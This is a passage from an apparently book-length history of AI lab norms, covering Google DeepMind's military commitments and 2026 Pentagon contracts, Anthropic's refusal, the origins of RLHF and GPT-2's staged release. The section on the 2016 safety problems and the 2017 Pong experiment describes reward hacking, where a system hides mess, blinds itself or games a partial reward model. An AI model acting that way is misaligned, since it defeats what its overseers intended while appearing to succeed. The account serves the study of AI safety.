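Turner quotes Hassabis as saying that the 2014 agreement specified that "no technology coming out of DeepMind" would serve military or intelligence purposes. Read literally, this would rule out translation software for an army as well as a guided missile. The public does not know whether the agreement contained exceptions, or what DeepMind could do if Google broke it.

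DeepMind's 2018 commitments were public but narrower. The company pledged not to take part in or support the making, trading or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Hassabis and Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer who later became the company's chief scientist, signed the pledge as individuals.

Google staff were protesting against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google let the contract lapse after roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition, according to Tom's Hardware. Google also published AI Principles in which it promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

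This was a norm in the full sense, because staff protested at a breach, the company's leaders felt they had to answer, and Google gave up business as a result. But the military still got what it wanted. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over the work, and Maven has since grown into a $13 billion programme.

Google stood to lose more business by keeping the promise after DeepMind merged with Google Brain in 2023. The combined lab builds Gemini, Google's main AI model, which Google sells to businesses and governments. If the 2014 clause still applied to everything DeepMind made, it now covered one of Google's most important products.

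DeepMind's rival OpenAI dropped its explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024, as Biddle (2026) notes in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Time magazine reported that in May that year nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the lab, signed a letter asking its leaders to end its ties with military organisations, but the letter did not have the effect that the Maven petition had.

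On 4 February 2025 Google removed the weapons and surveillance exclusions from its principles, and Hassabis co-wrote the post that announced the change. Google would now judge whether the likely benefits of a project substantially outweighed its risks. Hassabis argued that AI companies needed to work with democratic governments. In a later interview he said "nothing's changed about our principles", a claim Turner considers incompatible with the deletion.

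Google's new principles made it harder for staff to object to a weapons contract, though Hassabis may have meant that the company's underlying values were the same. An engineer who could once cite a sentence ruling the contract out would now have to show that the harm outweighed the benefit, often without knowing how the customer planned to use the model.

### The April 2026 agreement with the Pentagon

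In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). The following January, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Companies would no longer be able to prohibit particular lawful uses.

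Google tried at first to keep some limits. In mid-April, OECD's *Google Negotiates Pentagon Deal for Gemini AI with Safeguards* (2026) recorded that it was pressing for a contractual ban on domestic mass surveillance and on fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Less than two weeks later it signed an agreement that reportedly had these terms:

- The Pentagon may use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", as The Next Web reported.
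- Gemini "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control".
- Google has no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions, according to Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*.
- Google must adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, as described in Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*.

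Google confirmed that it had made a deal, but the full contract is classified. According to Slashdot's *Google and Pentagon Reportedly Agree On Deal For 'Any Lawful' Use* (2026), the detailed terms come from The Information, a technology news site that relied on a single anonymous source.

If the reported wording is accurate, the restrictions are weak. "Should not" expresses a wish, whereas a contract would normally create a duty with "shall not" or "will not". Somebody must also decide what human oversight is appropriate, and Google has no veto over that decision. On social media, Turner complained of "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", as quoted in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

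Google defended the agreement as a responsible way to support national security. It said it still shared the consensus that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and pointed to uses such as logistics, translation and cybersecurity. Governments do not usually let suppliers veto military operations, so Google's lack of a veto is not very unusual. But a supplier can rule out certain uses in advance without supervising any operation, and Google appears to have asked for such limits and then signed without them.

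| Year | Commitment | What it excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Acquisition agreement, as Hassabis described it | All military and intelligence use of DeepMind's technology |
| 2018 | DeepMind's public pledge | Lethal autonomous weapons |
| 2018 | Google's AI Principles | Weapons mainly meant to injure people; surveillance that violated international norms |
| 2025 | Google's revised principles | Neither weapons nor surveillance by name |
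| 2026 | Pentagon agreement, as reported | Nothing lawful; "should not" wording on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance |

More than 600 Google employees, some of them senior, had urged Pichai to refuse. Tech Newsday's *Google signs Pentagon AI deal despite internal employee opposition* (2026) reports that they objected to lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but wrote that their concern "extends beyond" these. Their letter reached Pichai the day before Google confirmed the deal, probably too late to affect the negotiations. It had far fewer signatures than the Maven petition.

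Part of the old norm survived. At about the same time, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms. It officially cited a lack of resources, but Tom's Hardware reported that internal records seen by Bloomberg showed the withdrawal followed an ethics review. Google's reviewers could apparently still stop a project that was obviously about weapons. A general agreement gives them much less to review, because the Pentagon can choose new uses for Gemini without bringing each one to Google as a separate project.

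On 1 May the Department of War announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, to put their technology on classified systems. The other seven, listed in a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), were Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which had by then absorbed xAI.

### Turner's campaign from the inside

Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, spent months trying to prevent the deal. He has given the only detailed public account of the internal effort, so he is the only source for the private conversations it describes. Other sources document the contract, the change to the principles and the staff letter.

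Turner wrote a 25-page proposal that Google could use as a counteroffer, with contract language and oversight methods. He says experts in military and surveillance law praised it. Under the plan, Google's chief scientist would appoint a body to review contracts. The company could overrule the body's advice, but would have to disclose this to all AI staff in a yearly report. Turner had noticed how easily Google dropped its 2018 exclusions, and wanted any future retreat to be visible.

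By Turner's account, he sent the proposal to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Some of their junior colleagues looked at it, but the senior staff never answered him, and Google signed the agreement a few weeks later. Turner learned of it late at night from a group chat. He says Google never announced it internally.

Turner also thought Dean could stop the deal by threatening to leave, because Google depended on him for Gemini. He persuaded Dean to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, and later met him for lunch. The New York Times reported in March that Google employees' signatures on the brief had added to some officials' worries about relying on the company.

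Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, because he expects such a threat would have won at least one binding limit in the contract. This inference is weak, since Dean may have objected strongly in private and lost, or Google may have judged offending the Pentagon riskier than losing him. Dean left Google by August, but nothing public connects his departure to the contract.

Turner left on 9 June without another job. A Google director also resigned that month over the military contracts, saying management had lost its moral compass (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). In October Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had started out working on electricity grids, resigned over Google's military work for the United States and Israel. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had used sick leave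 and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced the classified agreement. The BBC found that others had left or were preparing to, according to *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026).

These events count heavily against Hassabis's view of trust. He had a say in Google's decisions, as he wanted, when it deleted the exclusions and when it signed the agreement. Turner allows that his presence may have averted something worse, but argues that if that say was valuable, it should have produced at least one binding safeguard. Hassabis may have stopped believing that DeepMind should refuse military work, as his part in the 2025 change suggests. That would mean he wasn't weak, but it would also show that relying on him was dangerous, because the protection disappeared when he changed his mind.

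Turner concluded that society needs binding contracts, independent auditors, review bodies that a company cannot quietly dissolve, and eventually laws. His own plan still relied partly on personal trust, because the chief scientist would appoint the reviewers. The chief scientist he had in mind was gone within months.

### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic faced the same demand, but its limits were narrower. It had already loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contract still prohibited using its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

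On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, a label for products that might endanger the government's systems. Three days later his department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, as Bot Mutiny recounts. The government also told other federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and told military contractors they could not do even unrelated business with it.

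Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because the government had used two different laws. The results so far conflict:

- On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, permanently blocked the wider campaign. She left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, according to Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she found the designation to be "unlawful retaliation".
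- On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its supply chain under a separate procurement law. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that officials "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform national security tasks.

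On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling would give the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse wrote that a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

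Anthropic kept its limits although doing so hurt the company, but it had never promised to stay out of war. Under its 2025 contract it agreed to build prototypes for military use, as did the other three companies. In March the Wall Street Journal reported that US forces had used Anthropic's models to help identify targets in Iran, despite Hegseth's ban. According to Biddle, Amodei later told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether the models had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 schoolchildren. A prohibition on autonomous weapons does not cover an attack in which people make the final decision, and it does not let the supplier see how they reached that decision.

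### OpenAI's disputed wording

OpenAI signed its own agreement on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI claimed in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it had protected the same two limits and a third, against automated high-stakes decisions such as social credit scores. It published part of the contract, so outsiders can compare its claims with that wording.

The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control. On its own, this restriction adds little to the existing rules. If department policy allowed a certain drone to attack without a person's approval, for example, the restriction would not forbid OpenAI's model from directing it. Another July letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites experts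 who believe nothing in the published language on autonomous weapons constrains the department.

OpenAI answered that its protection does not depend on the clause alone. It will run the models on cloud servers, keep control of its own safety filters and involve staff with security clearances. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the agreement does not allow. It also maintains that the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so the government cannot loosen the restrictions by changing those laws and policies later. These safeguards are stronger than those reported for Google, if OpenAI can see enough of what happens on a classified network to use them.

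Surveillance caused a separate dispute. US agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers, and an AI model could analyse it on a vast scale. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Fortune (2026) that such analysis might amount to mass surveillance without breaking any law. On 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment that covers bought data and prohibits "intentionally" using its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

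The amendment addressed Jain's main point but left the question of intent open. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept (2026) that the word "intentional" was a "get out of jail free card". Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, did not believe the contract really excluded the intelligence agencies. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so he was not a neutral critic.

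After a lawsuit, the government released a document describing special OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would rarely decline a request. OpenAI said it had rejected this language in a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the final contract, then withdrew the confirmation, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). In the version dated 27 February, the government blacked out the text under the same heading. OpenAI's explanation may be correct, but outsiders cannot check it.

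### Who could refuse, and at what price

Anthropic could refuse because the people who believed in its limits also decided whether to sign. The contract was worth at most $200 million, which was little for a company valued at close to as much as OpenAI. The threat to its other business was much more serious, since many large companies do some work for the military and might have dropped Claude to protect that work. Lin's ruling removed much of that danger, but Anthropic could not have counted on the ruling in February.

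Google was richer than Anthropic and could more easily have survived losing a contract. It also had more to fear from an angry government, because it sells services across federal agencies and was fighting antitrust cases brought by the Justice Department. If Google had refused the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic might have been harder to single out. But once OpenAI and xAI had accepted those terms, Google could expect rivals to take any work it turned down, as Palantir had done with Maven.

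OpenAI tried to find a compromise between refusing and giving in. It accepted the Pentagon's main demand, kept some technical control and publicly opposed designating Anthropic a risk. It also asked the government to offer other labs the same terms. OpenAI avoided Anthropic's punishment, but its limits now depend heavily on wording that is only partly public.

DeepMind employees who still held to the founders' promise could not refuse military contracts on the lab's behalf. They could argue, sign letters or leave, and several quit. The independent board that the founders had sought might have given them another way to object, if it had survived and reviewed military contracts. To block this contract, all three DeepMind members would have had to vote against Alphabet and persuade two of the independent members to join them. But Hassabis had helped remove the weapons exclusions the year before,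 so DeepMind's three votes would have been in doubt.

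## Safety research as an ordinary part of building models

The first safety researchers inside AI labs wanted colleagues to treat harmful behaviour by an AI system as an engineering fault and to study it while building the system. This request was easier to accept than turning down military contracts, which costs a lab money and gives it nothing to sell. It grew into a norm that a lab should find out how its models can go wrong and train them to do what people intend. Commercial pressure has mostly helped this norm spread.

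### Five problems and a cleaning robot

A month after Karnofsky explained his interest in AI risk, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) set out five problems that researchers could start on with existing technology. Three of its six authors worked at Google Brain, one at OpenAI and two at universities. The six included Paul Christiano and the friends whose forecasts Karnofsky had relied on, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt.

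They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and illustrated each problem with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking.** The robot earns a reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision or covers the mess up.
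- **Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone, and people don't have time to check every such decision.
- **Safe exploration.** The robot experiments with ways of mopping and puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** The robot applies habits it learned in an office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

Simple fixes for these problems often fail. For example, a designer might try to protect the vase by penalising the robot for any change to the room. But people also change rooms, so the robot would have a reason to stop them moving the furniture.

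Until then, much of the public discussion of AI accidents had concerned superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. Amodei and colleagues thought people could discuss accidents usefully without such extreme scenarios, and that these scenarios could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They proposed experiments for each problem. An engineer who considered superintelligence a fantasy could still work on preventing a robot from hiding messes. Karnofsky had worried that research that looked foolish to leading scientists would discredit the whole field, and this approach also reduced that danger.

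Presenting safety as engineering had a drawback. Some of the faults on the list would annoy customers long before they endangered anyone, while others might matter only in much more powerful systems. A lab could fix the annoying ones for business reasons and still call the work safety research.

### How a machine learns from comparisons

In 2017 Christiano began working full-time at OpenAI, where Amodei was his manager. He wanted to train AI systems on people's evaluations of what the systems did. Christiano (2023) later recalled in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that most machine-learning researchers he had spoken to thought this would take too much human time to be practical. He considered using simulated feedback for the first test, but Amodei persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing.

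*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reported the results. Three of its authors worked at OpenAI and three at DeepMind, including Shane Legg, a DeepMind founder. They thanked both labs for encouraging the collaboration. Safety researchers at the two rival labs were thus publishing together within two years of OpenAI's launch.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which is a formula that scores what the system does. The system then learns by trial and error to earn a high total. This works well for a video game that already keeps score. It is much harder to write a formula for scrambling an egg, although most people can recognise a well-scrambled one. The 2017 method replaces the formula with people's judgments, in a repeating cycle:

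1. The system acts according to its policy, a neural network that chooses each action.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call them equally good or impossible to compare.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict which clips people choose.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that it earns more of the predicted reward. The new policy produces new clips for people to judge.

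The reward model scores each moment of a clip and adds up the scores. If the totals for clips A and B are $R_A$ and $R_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

Suppose clip A shows a robot starting to turn over in the air and scores 2, while clip B shows it lying on the floor and scores 1. Since $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^1$ about 2.72, the probability that a person prefers clip A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same answer. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Chess rating systems similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to estimate who will win.

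Training penalizes the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B. The more surprising choice, B, therefore changes the model more, lowering its score for A and raising its score for B. To allow for careless answers, the researchers also assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, which would reduce the 73% in the example to about 71%.

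### The backflip

The best-known test used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The researchers wanted it to do backflips, but it was unclear how to write a reward function for that. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and do it again.

The researchers judged the backflip clips themselves, but the method also worked with people who knew nothing about it. Contractors who had read only a sentence or two about each task provided most of the feedback for a set of standard robot exercises. With 700 comparisons per exercise, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward function. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons per game, and in *Qbert* the system never got past the first level.

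Christiano and colleagues also showed that human oversight could be cheap. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. Five thousand judgments cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, not much more than the $25 of computing for one Atari experiment.

One failure resembled the reward hacking described a year earlier. When the researchers collected all the judgments at the start of training, a system playing *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so its rallies went on endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of what people wanted, and the policy maximised that part. People had to keep judging new clips as the system's behaviour changed.

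### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Christiano next wanted to apply the method to language models, which learn to predict the next piece of text. An early prototype in 2017 did not look promising enough to expand. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, started a larger team in 2018 and completed a first version in 2019. Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. When Christiano left in 2021, Jan Leike, who had co-written the 2017 paper while at DeepMind, succeeded him. The work continued through several changes of leadership before OpenAI sold anything based on it.

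By then OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). GPT-3 could write fluently but often continued a request instead of fulfilling it. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced several more requests for stories.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI corrected this. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to some of the roughly 13,000 prompts used to train GPT-3 by imitation. They then ranked the model's answers to 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, then used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model to earn a higher predicted reward. The resulting model, InstructGPT, wrote the story when given the same French request, though the researchers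 had picked this prompt to show the difference.

OpenAI tested the models on prompts from customers whose data it had not used in training. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. In tasks such as summarising a document, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

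The results on harm were weaker. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction it was no better, and when told to be toxic it was much worse. Training had made it follow instructions more closely, which makes a model safer only if the person giving the instructions means well.

"What people intend" also had a narrow meaning here. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they agreed with each other about 73% of the time. OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' instructions, and the company's customers supplied most of the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model with this group's preferences, and did not claim it was the right group.

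In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default for its customers. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described this as the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product. ChatGPT followed in November. OpenAI (2022) trained it by the same methods, with contractors writing sample conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. The company warned that ChatGPT could give plausible but wrong answers and was often too wordy, partly because the people training it preferred longer answers that looked thorough. Two months later, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users.

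### Did this work mainly make AI easier to sell?

ChatGPT's success divided people who worked on AI risk. Some concluded that safety researchers had sped up the race they feared by solving a commercial problem for the labs. Microsoft had withdrawn an earlier chatbot, Tay, in 2016 because users got it to post abuse, and a company can build a much larger business on a chatbot whose responses are usually acceptable.

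In January 2023, Christiano defended his work on RLHF by arguing that researchers need to put basic solutions into practice before they can make much progress on harder alignment problems. Few people will work on a subtle failure of human feedback if nobody has built a system that learns from human feedback. Several more ambitious proposals also use components of RLHF. In one of them, debate, AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge an answer that would be hard to check alone.

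He thought RLHF had mattered little to the labs' revenue so far. He believed that imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that labs would have adopted RLHF anyway once they needed it. His "wild" guess was that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including early language-model training, had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He also thought it unwise to slow AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want, because companies might then advance faster later, when the systems were more dangerous.

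A critic who replied to the post found this hard to believe. He argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, and that most of that effect came from RLHF. He also pointed out that Anthropic, where many of the same people worked, was the only other leading lab to have built its own RLHF system.

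Christiano gave other reasons for ChatGPT's success: OpenAI had trained it for conversation and released it in a way that let many more people try it, and the public had not noticed how good language models had become. OpenAI's own account offers some support for this, because ChatGPT was built on GPT-3.5, a newer model than GPT-3. OpenAI had also offered models trained on human feedback as its default for ten months before ChatGPT, and they caused no comparable excitement. The comparison is imperfect, though, because OpenAI had trained those earlier models by a slightly different method.

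The InstructGPT experiments also give the critic some support. About 73% of the time, contractors preferred the full InstructGPT model to a version trained only by imitation. Reinforcement learning therefore improved the product noticeably, although a preference rate does not measure how many customers would have refused to pay for the weaker version. The critic later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically and had apparently been released without RLHF. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, and neither knew for certain how it had been trained.

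The two sides eventually moved closer on the numbers, though all of their figures are guesses. Once Christiano realised that the critic was counting all AI investment worldwide, which the critic put at $200–500 billion a year, he accepted that ChatGPT might have added $10 billion, or 2–5%. He thought an increase of that size might bring very powerful AI forward by a week or two. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected more of the money to go directly towards building such systems and worried about the number of new companies joining the race.

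Christiano also partly agreed with the criticism of his colleagues. He thought the stronger criticism was that people worried about safety had helped to train large language models at all. Amodei and Olah have since recalled that OpenAI's early work on making models larger took place within the safety team Amodei had started. The team wanted to forecast AI progress so that others would take the risks seriously.

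The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) makes a broader objection in *ASI existential risk*. He argues that much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities without making the world less vulnerable to them. Even a perfectly obedient AI could help someone design a weapon. Developers can train models to refuse, but others can remove that training. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars was enough to make an openly available model far more helpful to someone trying to produce a pandemic virus. If Nielsen is right, labs could solve every problem on the 2016 list without removing the largest danger.

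Alignment training probably made AI more profitable and brought in investment sooner. But labs might not have waited without it, because they had an obvious reason to look for a way to make their models follow instructions. Safety researchers found one early, which gave them more time to study its weaknesses and gave the labs a better product.

### Why it lasted

The 2022 results explain why managers had little reason to cut this work. Training the largest InstructGPT model took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations a second for a whole day.) A small InstructGPT model also gave better answers to customers' prompts than the much larger GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for OpenAI's customers, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models.

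They also discussed the "alignment tax", the loss of other abilities that alignment training can cause. The first version of InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, but mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text recovered most of the loss. The researchers considered keeping the tax low essential because "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption". They were right about the incentives, as Google showed when it gave up DeepMind's exclusion of military work once it wanted Pentagon contracts.

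Alignment training does well on the first of the three marks of a lasting norm, since it has outlasted the departure of nearly everyone who introduced it. Rival labs have also kept it, because dropping it would make their products worse. The second mark is that people follow a norm even when doing so requires a sacrifice. This has hardly been tested for the part of the work that customers can see, because a lab has a commercial reason to fix a model that ignores its users, whether or not it feels obliged to.

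Research into less visible failures is a harder test of the norm. People who rate a model may like confident, thorough-looking answers even when the answers are wrong. Detecting these errors takes time, and correcting them may make the product less appealing to customers. The labs still do a good deal of this research, which suggests that at least their safety staff feel obligations beyond sales. Those staff have often had to fight for independence and computing power.

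### Where alignment training falls short

Every leading lab now uses some form of alignment training, and researchers are still developing the original idea. *SP3O* (2026) describes a method that, like the one from 2017, learns from comparisons of short segments of behaviour. The method estimates how much better one segment is than the other and uses the estimates to adjust the policy directly, without a separate reward model.

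The labs' own researchers have long doubted that human feedback will be enough. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation linked to effective altruism, Leike said he and his OpenAI colleagues "fundamentally don't think that RLHF will scale". People can judge a backflip in four seconds, but they may be unable to judge a long piece of scientific work, or a program written by a system that knows more than they do. This is the scalable oversight problem described in 2016, and it gets worse as models improve.

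Safety staff at competing labs have continued to work together. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each tested the other's models for signs of misaligned behaviour and published the results. Rivals can share safety findings like these relatively easily, because each benefits if the other's models are less likely to cause a disaster, and because the findings reveal little about how to build a better product.

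OpenAI's researchers also admitted early on that such training can fail to carry over to new situations. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT sometimes accepted a false assumption in a question. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several possible reasons, though it added that no hard scientific evidence supported them. The researchers suspected that few training prompts had contained false assumptions, and that the model did not generalise well to questions containing them.

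Customers quickly notice when a model handles everyday requests badly, so a lab has a business reason to fix those failures. They are much less likely to notice that the same model would behave badly in a rare, high-stakes situation, so a lab that looks for such failures has to do so before anyone will pay for the work.

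## What labs agreed to publish and what they withheld

Safety researchers at rival labs found it fairly easy to share methods such as learning from human feedback. They found it harder to agree on whether a lab should withhold a result because someone might misuse it. Most AI researchers expected each other to publish, so anyone who wanted more caution had to weaken that norm before establishing a new one.

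### From open science to delayed disclosure

At its launch, OpenAI (2015) promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and to share any patents with the world. In a January 2016 email, which OpenAI released in 2024, cofounder and research director Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as the lab got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was right for the time being because it helped with recruitment.

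Two years later, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) made the most detailed early case for holding some research back. Its 26 authors included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of OpenAI, Helen Toner, then at Open Philanthropy, and several members of the Future of Humanity Institute. After a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, they examined how people might use AI to automate hacking, turn drones into weapons or spread propaganda. They asked whether researchers should sometimes delay publishing a finding or withhold it entirely.

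They borrowed the idea from computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in a web browser usually tells its maker privately, waits for a repair and then publishes the details. Brundage and colleagues suggested exploring similar arrangements for AI:

- assessing the risks of some research before publication;
- letting customers use a system through a central provider that keeps the technical details;
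- sharing sensitive results only with organisations that meet security and ethical standards.

Delaying publication helps only if someone can use the time to reduce the danger, as a browser's maker can by patching a security flaw. There is no similar fix for the public's willingness to believe fake news stories. At best, researchers can build tools to detect fakes and warn people about them.

In 2018, AI researchers who withheld results usually did so to protect intellectual property. In their report, Brundage and colleagues worried that labs would use fear of misuse as an excuse for secrecy that was really about "corporate competitiveness". They wanted any lab that became less open to explain why publicly, so that others could judge its reasons.

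### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI tested these ideas a year later with GPT-2, a language model trained on text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could write a page or more of coherent prose, but it also repeated itself, changed subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half its attempts were reasonable.

OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full GPT-2 model, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce abuse or spam. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, and noted that it had predicted in its Charter that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision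 was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped that only a few would at first, leaving time for a discussion of publication norms.

In May OpenAI turned this into a staged release, publishing smaller versions of the model first and larger ones later while watching for misuse. It also gave selected research partners early access to the larger versions. Synced (2019) dates the final release to 5 November, almost nine months after the first.

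| Version (parameters) | Released in 2019 | Share of full size | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | 8% | Not given |
| 355 million | May | 23% | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August | 50% | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November | 100% | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from surveys by Cornell University, one of four research partners. The score rose by 0.65 from the 355-million-parameter version to the 774-million-parameter version, but by only 0.19 when the size doubled again. This small gain made OpenAI more inclined to release the largest model, since people could already produce nearly as convincing text.

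One weakness in this reasoning is that each release becomes the baseline for the next, so a lab could reach a dangerous model through small steps that each looked harmless. The survey of whether readers believed a piece of text also did not measure how much damage someone could do with thousands of such texts.

In an earlier Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked the GPT-2 articles from a larger set of samples, as a propagandist probably would.

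The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism trained versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material. These models could write propaganda for each ideology. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's writing after the model had been trained further on specialised text.

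OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the text written by the largest model, which the lab considered too low for the detector to work alone. OpenAI thought a working system would need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. Suppose a website receives a million posts a day, 10,000 of them machine-written. A detector that classifies both kinds correctly 95% of the time would catch 9,500 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 written by people, so more than four in five flagged posts would be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990.

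By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it admitted that it could not know of every threat. This is weak evidence that the staged release worked, because people may have held back either for lack of the best model or because GPT-2 was never very useful to them. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes Clark, OpenAI's former policy director, looking back on the decision. Clark still thought that risks forecast from a good understanding of the technology would eventually appear, but wrote that "we have a poor record" of judging when they will arrive and how severe they will be.

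### Was it a publicity stunt?

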